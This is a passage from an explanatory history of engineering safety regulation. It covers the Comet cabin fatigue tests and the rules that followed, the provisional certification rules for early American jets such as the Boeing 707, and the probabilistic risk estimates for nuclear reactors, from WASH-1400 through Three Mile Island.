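Investigators still had to explain how de Havilland's nose section had survived 18,000 cycles. They fixed strain gauges, which measure tiny changes in length, near the window corners of Yoke Uncle and used the readings to estimate that the stress at the edge of the skin reached 43,000 pounds per square inch at normal working pressure. This was about two-thirds of the metal's breaking stress, high enough to explain a short life.

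De Havilland objected that the estimate could not be right. It implied a stress at the edge of 86,000 pounds per square inch at twice the working pressure, which would have broken the metal in the strength test. Cohen's technical advisers explained that aluminium alloy stretches before it breaks. At the corners, a small area of metal stretched permanently and passed some of its load to the skin around it. The cabin therefore survived the test, with no visible sign of how high the stress had been.

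The stretching also protected the test section afterwards. When the engineers released the pressure, the skin around each corner sprang back to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal at the corner, which was now slightly too big for its place. The next time the pressure rose, it had to overcome this squeeze before it could put the corner in tension.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently at an illustrative 50,000 pounds per square inch and cannot carry more than that. The other figures follow from the measured 43,000. A minus sign means the metal is being squeezed.

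| Stress at the window corner (pounds per square inch) | Nose section, tested to twice working pressure | Airliner, tested to 1⅓ times |
|---|---|---|
| If the metal could not stretch permanently | 86,000 | 57,000 |
| With permanent stretching | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| After the pressure is released | 50,000 − 86,000 = −36,000 | 50,000 − 57,000 = −7,000 |
| At the next normal working pressure | −36,000 + 43,000 = 7,000 | −7,000 + 43,000 = 36,000 |

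The stress at the corner still changes by 43,000 in every cycle. In the nose section, most of that change only relieves compression, which does little to open a crack, but in the airliner nearly all of it pulls the metal apart. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true difference between the two was probably smaller.

De Havilland's own strength test had thus made the cabin it tested unusually durable. Harper knew in 1953 that the earlier overload might have lengthened the section's life. But 18,000 cycles was so far beyond the 800 flights of the busiest Comet that he did not think the effect mattered, and Cohen considered this reasonable at the time.

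According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, the overload was at least a partial explanation, though there could be no direct proof. The test section also differed from a real cabin in other ways, including a stiff bulkhead that closed its open end near the critical windows and may have changed the stress around them. Scatter could explain why the nose section lasted six times as long as Yoke Uncle, but it is a less convincing explanation for why it lasted 14 times as long as Yoke Peter. Allowing for scatter would not have saved the aircraft either. If a very cautious engineer had assumed that the nose section was the strongest possible specimen and divided its 18,000 cycles by nine, the result would have been 2,000 flights, which is still more than either lost Comet had made.

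### Rules after the Comet

The Air Registration Board decided that makers of new pressurised airliners would have to provide at least two airframes for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, Britain then changed its rules in July 1956 to require a repeated loading test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. De Havilland planned a thicker skin and redesigned windows for later Comets, to reduce stress everywhere and make small flaws less likely to start a crack.

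A fatigue test on one unused airframe avoids de Havilland's main error, but it still gives only one result, and fatigue lives vary widely. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in November 1954 that a witness at the inquiry wanted makers to test about six copies of each vulnerable part and perhaps a whole aircraft. Testing six whole aircraft would have cost far too much.

The United States gave designers a choice. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Miscellaneous Amendments Resulting from the 1955 Annual Airworthiness Review* (1956) took effect in March 1956 and offered two ways to deal with fatigue:

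- Under the fatigue-strength option, the designer showed by analysis, tests or both that the structure could withstand the repeated loads expected in service. The service history of similar aircraft could count as evidence. The cabin, or representative parts of it, had to go through pressure cycles only "when circumstances require".
- Under the fail-safe option, the designer assumed that one main part of the structure had already failed, or had obviously partly failed, from fatigue. The rest then had to carry a specified load without a catastrophe.

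The limit load is the greatest load expected in service. Dayton Aerospace gives the fail-safe load as 80 per cent of the limit load, multiplied by 1.15 to allow for the jolt when a part breaks. The damaged aircraft therefore had to withstand 92 per cent of the limit load.

The first option was looser than the British rule, because a designer could satisfy it without testing a whole cabin. The second option dealt with uncertainty much as reactor designers did when they assumed that a pipe had already broken. An engineer did not need to know how many flights a part would last or which flaw would start the crack, which is a great advantage when fatigue lives vary as much as the Comet's did.

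But a fail-safe structure protects passengers only if someone finds the broken part before the next one fails. The 1956 rule did not specify how long an aircraft could safely fly with such damage, or cover cracks spreading into neighbouring parts. It also assumed a single failure, while an old aircraft may have small cracks in many places at once, so that the parts meant to take over the load are weak too. The Federal Register (1998) records a later rule change meant to prevent such widespread cracking during an airliner's planned service life. By then, designers generally had to evaluate how well a structure tolerated damage or set a safe life for it.

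### What could a regulator have required in 1952?

Cohen concluded that nobody could fairly have expected more. De Havilland had followed good engineering practice and exceeded every country's requirements. The Air Registration Board, like other experts, believed that a strong enough cabin would not fatigue. Even a rule requiring repeated loading tests might not have helped. Unless it also required an unused cabin, de Havilland could have met it with the same nose section it had already overloaded, and passing would have made everyone even more confident.

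There is also a good case that a regulator could have asked for the right test. Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, and Cohen's advisers called the main principles of designing against it "widely known and soundly founded". The danger had even appeared in a popular novel, Nevil Shute's *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing the novel. Engineers also understood in general terms how an overload could protect metal from fatigue, and sometimes applied one deliberately.

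The equipment was also available. Engineers normally used water to test pressure cabins to breaking point, and Farnborough had the Comet's tank ready within weeks. A regulator could have required de Havilland to put one complete, unused cabin through 10,000 cycles before the Comet carried passengers. Even a cabin three times as durable as Yoke Uncle's would have failed that test. The test would have used up an aircraft and caused some months' delay, but nobody would have had to calculate the stress at a window corner or guess where the cabin would break.

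The second answer is more convincing about what was possible, although it doesn't show that anyone was negligent. Experience with wings had already given the regulator a reason to doubt that a strength test was enough. But designers had started testing wings for fatigue only after some had failed in service. To require fatigue tests of the Comet's cabin in 1952, a regulator would have had to apply that lesson before any cabin had failed.

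## Rules and trial service for the first American jets

Boeing and Douglas were selling jets before American regulators had finished the rules for them. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s in October 1955 (Cross 2023, *8/15/1958*). By 1957 the Civil Aeronautics Board had updated most of its airliner rules (Part 4b) for jets, including the rules on fatigue. It had not updated the performance rules, which cover how much runway an airliner needs and how steeply it must be able to climb. Those rules were nearly twelve years old and written for piston engines.

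A manufacturer had to meet only the rules in force on the day it applied for a type certificate, so new rules would not bind the many that had already applied. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed this gap on 23 July 1957 with a special regulation, SR-422, titled *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1957). It covered every turbine-powered airliner that did not yet have a certificate, whenever its maker had applied. It also let the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics, who applied the Board's rules to particular aircraft, enforce any recent amendment he thought necessary.

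### The same safety as piston airliners

The Board had no accident rate for jets, so it aimed for a level of safety "generally similar" to the one its rules already provided for piston airliners. It went through the old margins one by one, tightening some and relaxing others. This approach did not require predicting how often jets would crash, but it could protect only against dangers that jets shared with older aircraft, and the Comet had shown that jets also had new ones.

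The largest change concerned air temperature. Hot air is thinner, so engines produce less thrust and wings need more speed to lift the same weight. The old rules required certain rates of climb at a standard temperature, which did too little to ensure that an aircraft could climb well enough on a hot day. SR-422 required manufacturers to determine an aircraft's performance at every temperature, altitude and weight at which airlines would use it. The Board lowered the required climb figures because aircraft now had to meet them on the hottest days too. An airliner could therefore take off heavier than before in cold weather but had to be lighter in hot weather.

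Landing distance was the exception. Years of study had not produced a satisfactory way to calculate how temperature affected it, so the Board kept a large fixed margin instead. A jet had to be able to stop within 60 per cent of the runway at its destination, so one that needed 6,000 feet could land only on a runway of at least 10,000 feet. The remaining 40 per cent had to cover temperature and anything else that might lengthen a landing.

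### Losing an engine

SR-422 assumed that an engine would fail at the worst moment of the take-off. The manufacturer chose the speed for this assumed failure, and the runway had to be long enough for the pilot either to stop from that speed or to continue the take-off and reach a height of 35 feet.

An aircraft that carried on also had to meet a minimum climb gradient, which the Board expressed as the height gained as a percentage of the distance flown. At 3 per cent, an aircraft gains about 180 feet in a nautical mile. The table gives the minimum gradients for a four-engine jet, such as the 707, in SR-422 and in its revision a year later.

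| Stage of flight | July 1957 | July 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after take-off, wheels down, one engine failed | Above 0 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Wheels up, one engine failed | 3.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| End of the take-off climb, one engine failed | 1.8 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Climb during an approach, one engine failed | 2.8 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Climb after an abandoned landing, all engines running | 4.0 per cent | 3.2 per cent |

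An aircraft also had to pass well to one side of obstacles such as hills and buildings, or clear them by 35 feet plus 1 per cent of their distance from the end of the runway, which came to 135 feet for an obstacle 10,000 feet away. On long routes, a four-engine jet had to stay within 90 minutes of a suitable airport or be able to reach one after losing two engines at once.

This was the same approach as assuming a broken pipe in a reactor, but aircraft designers had a great advantage because a test pilot could shut down an engine on a real airliner and measure what happened. SR-422 let manufacturers calculate a take-off from segments they had measured separately, but they then had to fly complete take-offs to check that the calculation was conservative. The Administrator also had to find that "crews of average skill" could carry out the procedures consistently in ordinary service.

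### Half the headwind

A headwind shortens a take-off because air is already moving over the wings before the aircraft starts to roll, while a tailwind lengthens it. The wind can change between the report and the take-off, so SR-422 let manufacturers count at most half of a headwind and made them count at least one and a half times any tailwind.

If an aircraft accelerates steadily, the length of its run depends on the square of its speed over the ground:

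run in wind = run in still air × (ground speed ÷ airspeed)²

Suppose a jet lifts off at an airspeed of 150 knots after a run of 7,000 feet in still air. With a 20-knot headwind, its ground speed at liftoff is 130 knots. The rule counts only 10 knots of that wind, which gives a ground speed of 140 knots.

| Reported wind | Wind counted | Run if the report is right | Run under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
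| 20-knot headwind | 10 knots | 5,260 feet | 6,100 feet |
| 10-knot tailwind | 15 knots | 7,960 feet | 8,470 feet |

The rule adds about 840 feet to the first take-off and 510 feet to the second. If the headwind drops by half, or the tailwind grows by half, the aircraft still has enough runway. The percentages are round numbers, and the Board did not explain in the regulation how it chose them.

### Rules on probation

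The Board wrote that it had used the best information available but expected to improve the rules because of "the present limited operating experience" with turbine airliners. It would consider making the rules permanent only after they had been "reasonably verified by practical application".

The Civil Aeronautics Board revised the rule within a year, issuing SR-422A, *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1958). The original rule had based take-off distance only on a take-off with a failed engine. SR-422A also required the take-off distance to be at least 15 per cent longer than the distance needed with all engines running, to leave a margin for routine flights. If a jet needed 7,000 feet with all engines running, its take-off distance could not be less than 8,050 feet.

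The Board also had to clarify when a jet could leave the ground. SR-422 required the aircraft to accelerate "on or near the ground" to a safe climbing speed, and people disagreed about whether it could lift off sooner. Jets gain speed so quickly that they tend to overshoot the lift-off speed, and holding them down until they reached climbing speed would have wasted runway. SR-422A therefore let pilots raise the nose earlier, but only at a speed at least 10 per cent above one at which tests had shown no dangerous behaviour, such as a ground stall, in which the nose is so high that the aircraft cannot accelerate or climb away. This danger was already known because two Comets had crashed this way in 1952 and 1953.

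Another change allowed for the slow response of jet engines when a pilot abandons a landing. SR-422 had measured the climb with the engines already at take-off power. Under SR-422A, manufacturers could count only the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot began to open the throttles from idle. The Civil Aeronautics Board also lowered the required gradient from 4.0 to 3.2 per cent, but this did not necessarily make the rule easier to meet, because the test was now more realistic. As a further safeguard, the Board applied the take-off weight limits to landings.

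The Civil Aeronautics Board reported "strong representation" from industry that several of its new safety factors were too high and should be reduced until there was more experience. The Board replied that reducing them would not be in the public interest until experience showed that they were "in fact overly conservative". This put the burden of proof on those who wanted smaller margins. In the same revision, however, the Board accepted a complaint that one rule for flight with two failed engines was too cautious. It required the aircraft to be able to climb at 2,000 feet instead of 5,000, but added a requirement for reserve fuel.

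The new Federal Aviation Agency had taken over the rules by the next revision, SR-422B, *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1959), which changed the lift-off rule again. Certification work had shown that tying lift-off speed to stalling speed was unnecessary and might penalise aircraft that handled well, so the agency instead required a margin above the lowest speed at which each type could safely leave the ground. It also reduced some margins for twin-engine aircraft, citing a statistical analysis for one of the reductions without giving the figures.

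Engineers and regulators learned most of this from designing and testing jets rather than from airliner crashes. But some gaps in the rules became apparent only with new designs. The climb rules, for example, covered aircraft with two or four engines. The Federal Aviation Agency issued an amendment for three-engine aircraft in December 1962, according to its *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1963). SR-422B was still a special regulation then, and its provisions entered the permanent airliner rules, Part 25, in 1965.

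Each revision applied only to types certified after a set date, so the earliest jets could keep flying under the version written with the least knowledge. The agency recognised this problem in 1959. It had concluded that all turbine airliners needed more room to the side of obstacles after take-off, and it began preparing a change to all three versions at once. Regulators have sometimes applied new rules to much older types. The current *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* include a special regulation on fault tolerance in fuel tank systems, which covers large turbine airliners with type certificates issued after 1 January 1958, including the 707.

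### Features that no rule covered

The Board could not list every new device that a manufacturer might put on a jet. Part 4b therefore let the Administrator impose special conditions (extra requirements for a particular aircraft) to prevent unsafe features and keep safety at the level the rules intended. He could also accept a design that broke a rule if something else about the design made up for it. In either case, he had to be satisfied that nothing about the aircraft made it unsafe for airline use.

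The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1959) gives examples from propeller aircraft of how officials approved equipment that the rules did not fully cover. They wrote separate policies for propellers that could reverse their thrust to slow an aircraft. The rules also did not specifically cover devices that automatically turned a failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, but officials accepted these as providing equivalent safety if they met certain conditions.

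After the official performance tests, the aircraft made further flights to check that it and its equipment were reliable. The number of flights depended on how complex the aircraft was, how many new features it had, and how much experience there was with the type and its components. A design with a short record therefore needed more testing. Officials could also consider ground tests and flying by the manufacturer, the armed forces or airlines.

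Before issuing a type certificate, the government therefore had to judge for itself whether the aircraft was safe, as well as check it against a list of requirements, as Kreindler (1962) explains in *Admissibility and Effect of Government Approval and Certification of Aircraft*. In his example, the Lockheed Electra, a turbine-powered airliner with propellers, the government authorised Lockheed's employees to carry out many of the analyses and tests. Government staff reviewed the results, witnessed every major test and ran many of their own, spending about 19,000 engineering hours on the project.

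That is roughly nine or ten years of work for one person, yet two Electras broke up in the air in 1959 and 1960, apparently because of their design. Special conditions allow officials to act on a danger that the rules do not mention, but, like the rest of certification, they depend on someone noticing the danger first.

### Airline crews without passengers

By 1958 American airlines had ordered several hundred turbine airliners, for nearly two billion dollars. Manufacturers normally began building a new type before they had finished certifying it, so aircraft could be ready months before they were allowed to carry passengers. The airlines wanted to use those months to train crews and mechanics, but the Administrator doubted that he had the authority to let them.

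On 20 June 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board gave him that authority through SR-425, *Provisional Certification and Operation of Multi-Engine Turbine-Powered Transport Airplanes* (1958). The regulation added a stage between a manufacturer's test flights and passenger service.

| Stage | Permitted flying | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate | Mostly test flights by the manufacturer | A finding that the manufacturer could test the aircraft safely |
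| Provisional certificates | Crew training, service tests and simulated airline flights | At least 100 hours on the type and 5 on the particular aircraft, with official flight tests under way |
| Full certificates | Airline service with paying passengers | Proof that the design met all the rules and that the aircraft matched the design |

Only a company that had already certified and produced an airliner could apply. During the 100 hours, the manufacturer had to fly the new type through every manoeuvre required for the full certificate. It also had to state that the aircraft was safe for the permitted uses and supply a provisional flight manual. If it had not yet established a limit, such as a maximum speed, it had to restrict the aircraft's operation until it did. The Administrator then had to find that nothing about the aircraft made it unsafe within those restrictions.

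A provisional certificate lasted six months, a period the Board chose so that only aircraft close to full certification would qualify. If full certification came sooner, the provisional certificate could continue for another 60 days, which gave airlines time to return aircraft to the factory for any changes the official tests had shown were needed.

The airlines had to keep flight logs and inspection records and show them to the manufacturer and the Administrator. They also needed approved procedures for using runways with flight paths over populated areas. If the manufacturer or the Administrator decided that an aircraft needed a change for safety, it could not fly until the change was made. The words "provisional airworthiness" had to appear beside every entrance to the aircraft in letters at least two inches high.

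The Board did not let the airlines carry paying passengers on these flights, and when they asked to carry cargo and mail, it refused for the time being. It said it might reconsider after seeing how the training programmes went, but an airline would have to show that such flights advanced safety and were not based "solely on economic considerations".

The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, wanted a longer minimum flying time for both provisional certificates. The Board agreed that more flying might be desirable but thought its minimums adequate for the kind of flying it was allowing. It did not explain why it chose 100 hours. The union's doubts were reasonable, because 100 trouble-free hours, like 100 trouble-free reactor-years, would rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 33. They also would not have exposed a weakness like the Comet's, which took hundreds of flights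 to appear.

The Board's answer is easier to defend if the 100 hours were meant to catch obvious faults and the other restrictions to limit the harm from any that remained. A crash during training would have killed a few crew members and perhaps people on the ground, but no passengers. The pilots took most of that risk, though, so their union had a good reason to object.

The Board was less careful about collecting evidence. It had considered requiring flight recorders on these aircraft, which would have kept measurements from some of the first airline flights of American jets. Commenters called the requirement extremely burdensome, and even an airline that had planned to install recorders could not be sure they would arrive in time. The Board only urged the companies to install them as soon as possible.

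### From training flights to sales flights

The Board adopted a second version, SR-425A, a month after the first, which allowed certain manufacturers as well as airlines to conduct training and service tests. In April 1960 the Federal Aviation Agency replaced SR-425A with SR-425B, which extended provisional certificates to piston-engine airliners, helicopters and private aircraft. It also let manufacturers use them for sales demonstrations and market surveys.

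The new version of the rule, the Federal Aviation Agency's *Provisional Certification and Operation of Aircraft* (1961), known as SR-425C, had two classes of certificate. Class I required 50 hours of flying on a prototype and lasted up to 24 months. Only manufacturers could use it, but these now included engine makers that had fitted their own engines to an existing aircraft. Class II was for airliners and kept the original rule's 100 hours of flying and six-month limit. SR-425C also let the agency count suitable provisional flights towards the proving flights that airlines had to make before starting a service.

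The scheme for gathering safety evidence later gained commercial uses. In 1958 the Board justified it as a way to gain experience before carrying passengers, and turned down cargo flights that would only make money. Three years later the agency approved sales flights by engine makers, partly because they would help "the promotion and development of civil aeronautics". It judged that its requirements would keep such flights safe. Ordinary passengers still could not board. Anyone carried needed a genuine interest in the flight or special permission, and the operator had to tell them about the aircraft's provisional status.

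### The 707 enters service

Boeing flew the 367-80, a prototype for its jet transports, in July 1954. The first production 707 flew on 20 December 1957, according to FlightGlobal's *How the jet travel era began in earnest*. Boeing delivered the first 707 to Pan Am on 15 August 1958, about eight weeks after SR-425 took effect and before the type had its full certificate. SR-425 was meant for this period, when an airline had an aircraft but could not yet sell seats on it.

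HistoryCentral's *Boeing 707 Takes to the Air* dates the 707's type certificate to 18 September. SR-422A was compulsory only for aircraft certified after 30 September, so the 707 had to meet only the original SR-422, though Boeing could choose to meet SR-422A.

BOAC's redesigned Comet 4 carried the first passengers across the Atlantic by jet on 4 October. Pan Am followed on 26 October with a 707 flight from New York to Paris. EBSCO's *Boeing 707 Begins Commercial Service* gives the load as 111 passengers and 12 crew. The production 707 had first flown only ten months earlier. Regulators had good measurements of its take-offs, climbs and landings, but no record of how it held up over years of airline service.

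### Novel aircraft today

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the agency has been called since 1967, still uses special conditions. They apply to one applicant's aircraft and are "not a rule of general applicability", according to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* notice for the Javelin, a small jet with engines inside its fuselage. They can also fill gaps in the general rules until those rules are updated. In the 1970s, when a manufacturer first applied to certify a jet under the rules for small airplanes, those rules lacked many of the requirements for turbine engines, and the FAA supplied many of them through special conditions.

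Old certificates can combine several generations of rules. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* notice for the Sabreliner 60, an early business jet, lists part of SR-422B and an earlier set of special conditions among the original design requirements. The FAA was considering the installation of new electronics that strong radio signals might disrupt.

Electric air taxis are a harder case because many take off vertically like a helicopter and fly on wings like an airplane. The FAA treats them as a special class and sets criteria for each design, using its existing rules where they fit and writing new ones otherwise. It published final criteria for Joby Aviation's five-seat aircraft in March 2024 and issued general guidance in July 2025 to give later applicants a common starting point. Europe's regulator instead wrote one special condition in 2019 for small vertical-take-off aircraft as a group.

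The FAA's operating rules for these aircraft are provisional in much the same way as SR-422 was. The agency adopted many of them in October 2024 as a special regulation lasting ten years, and plans to use the experience from that period to write permanent rules.

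## Calculated probabilities and the record that followed

Aviation regulators expected to correct their rules for jets after a few years of service. The AEC did not want to learn about reactor accidents from experience, so it tried to estimate how likely they were. According to Wellock, it first relied on a poll of experts, putting the probability of the disaster in WASH-740 at around one in a million for each year a reactor ran. It also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability.

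When Brookhaven reworked the study in the mid-1960s, the AEC tried to replace the guess with a calculation. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, used the few available operating data and could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which combined judgement with data on component failures, gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates were useless. The first was so high mainly because reactors had run so little, and the second depended on assumptions that no one could check against a record.

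Manufacturers gave even smaller probabilities. In a dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer of the AEC called this "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, thought shutdown systems failed about once in every thousand times they were needed, because a fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the backup components at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

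### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers needed a way to combine failures they had seen, such as pumps not starting, into an estimate of the probability of an accident they had not seen. In 1962 Bell Labs developed the fault tree for the American ballistic missile programme. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards through everything that could cause it. An event tree starts with a mishap and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. Probabilistic risk assessment uses both.

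Here is a small example with invented numbers. A pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two pumps can then cool the core, but both take their electricity from one switchboard. Each pump fails once in 100 times and the switchboard once in 1,000. Cooling fails if the switchboard fails or both pumps do, so the fault tree gives a probability of

0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011

This ignores the tiny chance that everything fails together. The event tree then follows the accident from the broken pipe. If the containment fails in one core melt out of ten, the possible outcomes are as follows.

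| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | About once in 1,000 reactor-years |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | About once in a million |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | About once in 9 million |

The great attraction of this method is that analysts can do the calculation without ever having seen a core melt. But suppose that in one accident out of 100 the operators misread their instruments and turn the pumps off. The probability that cooling fails rises from 0.0011 to 0.0111, and the core melts ten times as often. An analyst who doesn't think of that mistake will get the lower probability and won't be able to find the error by checking the arithmetic.

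### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to apply the method to whole power stations. The AEC's general manager hoped the result would replace WASH-740, whose estimated death toll opponents of nuclear power quoted constantly. James Ramey, a commissioner who remembered the failed estimates of 1965, was reluctant to study consequences at all, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

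About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it day to day. By the time they finished, the AEC no longer existed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. The team analysed a pressurised-water reactor and a boiling-water reactor, using records of component failures and estimates of how often operators and maintenance workers make mistakes. It then used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data to estimate the harm to people living nearby.

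| Accident | Estimated probability per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least 10 people die within about a year | 1 in 3 million |
| At least 100 die | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 1,000 die | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 die, the highest toll calculated | 1 in a billion |

These figures leave out later cancer deaths. For an accident with a probability of one in a million, the team expected about 170 extra cancer deaths a year, mostly over the following few decades.

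The core-melt figure surprised even the people who calculated it. In May 1973 Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a melt with serious effects on health, which persuaded them to let him continue. The draft of August 1974 put the probability of any core melt at one in 17,000. Wellock writes that this ended the hold "one in a million" had on regulators. The two figures are for different events. WASH-1400 contradicted the belief that a core would almost never melt, but not the old guess about catastrophes, because it concluded that most core melts would harm hardly anyone outside the plant.

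WASH-1400 found that small leaks, routine disturbances, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the complete break of a large pipe, the accident around which the AEC had built its emergency cooling rules. It also found that burst pressure vessels, which had worried the ACRS, contributed almost nothing.

### The Lewis review

Most of the controversy concerned the study's executive summary, which reported that 100 reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people in a given year than a meteor striking an American population centre. The summary also compared reactor accidents with air crashes and fires, whose frequency could be counted. Critics attacked both the comparisons and the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included Herbert Kouts, the former ACRS chairman.

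Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that fault trees and event trees were a sound method but that the team had not applied them well enough to support its confidence. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the margins of error, which the summary had put at a factor of five either way, were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inadequate treatment of shared causes, all of which could make the estimates too low. But the team had also used some of the regulators' pessimistic assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising, which could make the estimates too high.

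The reviewers added that no fault tree or event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. The study had conceded that it could not prove it had found every important accident, but considered it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the result much. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed.

Others thought the calculated probabilities overstated the risk. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the 1974 draft and called its accident probabilities generally too conservative. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier work by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the results were most likely quite pessimistic, and that any error in the optimistic direction would be less than a factor of four. This may be fair for the accidents the analysts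 had listed, but it is hard to see how anyone could put such a limit on the effect of accidents nobody had listed.

Early in 1979 the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and accepted the reviewers' warning about the study's absolute figures. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that Rasmussen's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

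### How much a clean record proves

A simple piece of statistics shows what Lewis meant. Suppose that accidents happen at a constant average rate of r per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is

e^(−rN)

The probability of having no accidents falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/N, the probability of at least one accident would therefore have been more than 95 per cent. Statisticians call 3/N the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

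WASH-1400 counted some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, in reactors of the types it studied, without any melted fuel. Fuel had melted in the Fermi reactor and SL-1, but neither counted because Fermi used sodium and SL-1 belonged to the Army. The upper bound was 3/200, or one core melt in about 67 reactor-years, though the true rate could have been far lower. To establish a rate below one in 20,000 reactor-years from experience alone, the industry would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors running, and a rate below one in a million would have required 3 million reactor-years.

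A factor of about 300 therefore had to come from the calculation, because the record could not establish it. Frank von Hippel, another of the reviewers, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in a footnote, where he doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was "well below the limit set by experience".

The bound also treats every reactor-year as equal. In the 1970s utilities were building much larger reactors than the early ones, so the first plants' clean record did not fully apply to the new ones.

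### Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was revising its draft, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a candle to a gap in a wall to check for air leaks. Foam packed around the cables in the gap caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged some 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling of one of the two running reactors. The operators kept that reactor's core covered with water using pumps intended for other purposes, and no fuel melted.

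Regulators already knew that one cause could disable several safety systems, and Epler had mentioned electrical fires. But the single-failure rule did not require designers to assume a fire that burned through the cables of several systems at once. Browns Ferry had the spare equipment the rules required, but too many of its cables ran close together.

The Browns Ferry fire supports both halves of the Lewis review, because it came from a cause that the reviewers thought the study had underrated and ended safely because of improvisation that the study had left out. The NRC later searched 19,400 reports of incidents at American plants between 1969 and 1979 for events that could have led to severe damage. It found 169, of which 52 were significant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* notes that Browns Ferry came second on the list.

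### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania, began early on 28 March 1979. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) retells Charles Perrow's account of it. Moisture from a blocked filter interrupted the supply of water that carried heat away from the reactor. Closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed.

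The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. A misleading light in the control room made the valve appear closed, and water drained through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

WASH-1400 had already identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as major risks, and the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected WASH-1400's finding. Perrow considered Three Mile Island a "normal" accident that nobody could have predicted, but that is true only of the exact sequence of events.

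The operating record also contained a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at low power, and the core was unharmed. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a proper warning about the incident.

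The accident also tested the AEC's older assumptions about releases. Under the method that DiNunno and colleagues published in 1962, a reactor of this size, about 2,770 megawatts of heat, would leak roughly 1,400 curies of iodine-131 in the first two hours after a meltdown. Three Mile Island released about 15 curies in all, largely because most of the iodine stayed in the water. The pessimistic assumptions left a very large margin in this case. But most of what escaped travelled in water through ordinary pipes to a neighbouring building that was not designed to hold it, whereas the method assumed leakage through the containment walls. The containment and the reactor vessel both survived, although molten fuel had collected at the bottom of the vessel.

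American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. If the true rate was WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, there was about one chance in 40 of seeing one so soon. If the rate was one in a million, the chance was one in 2,000. The accident therefore made the one-in-a-million rate very hard to believe, but it was only weak evidence against WASH-1400.

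### The worldwide record

Four more power reactors have since suffered major core melts, one at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. That is one melted core for about every 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident for about every 7,000 if the three cores at Fukushima count as one. Downer cites estimates from 2011 and 2012 that range from one in 1,300 reactor-years to one in 3,600, depending on what counts as a meltdown.

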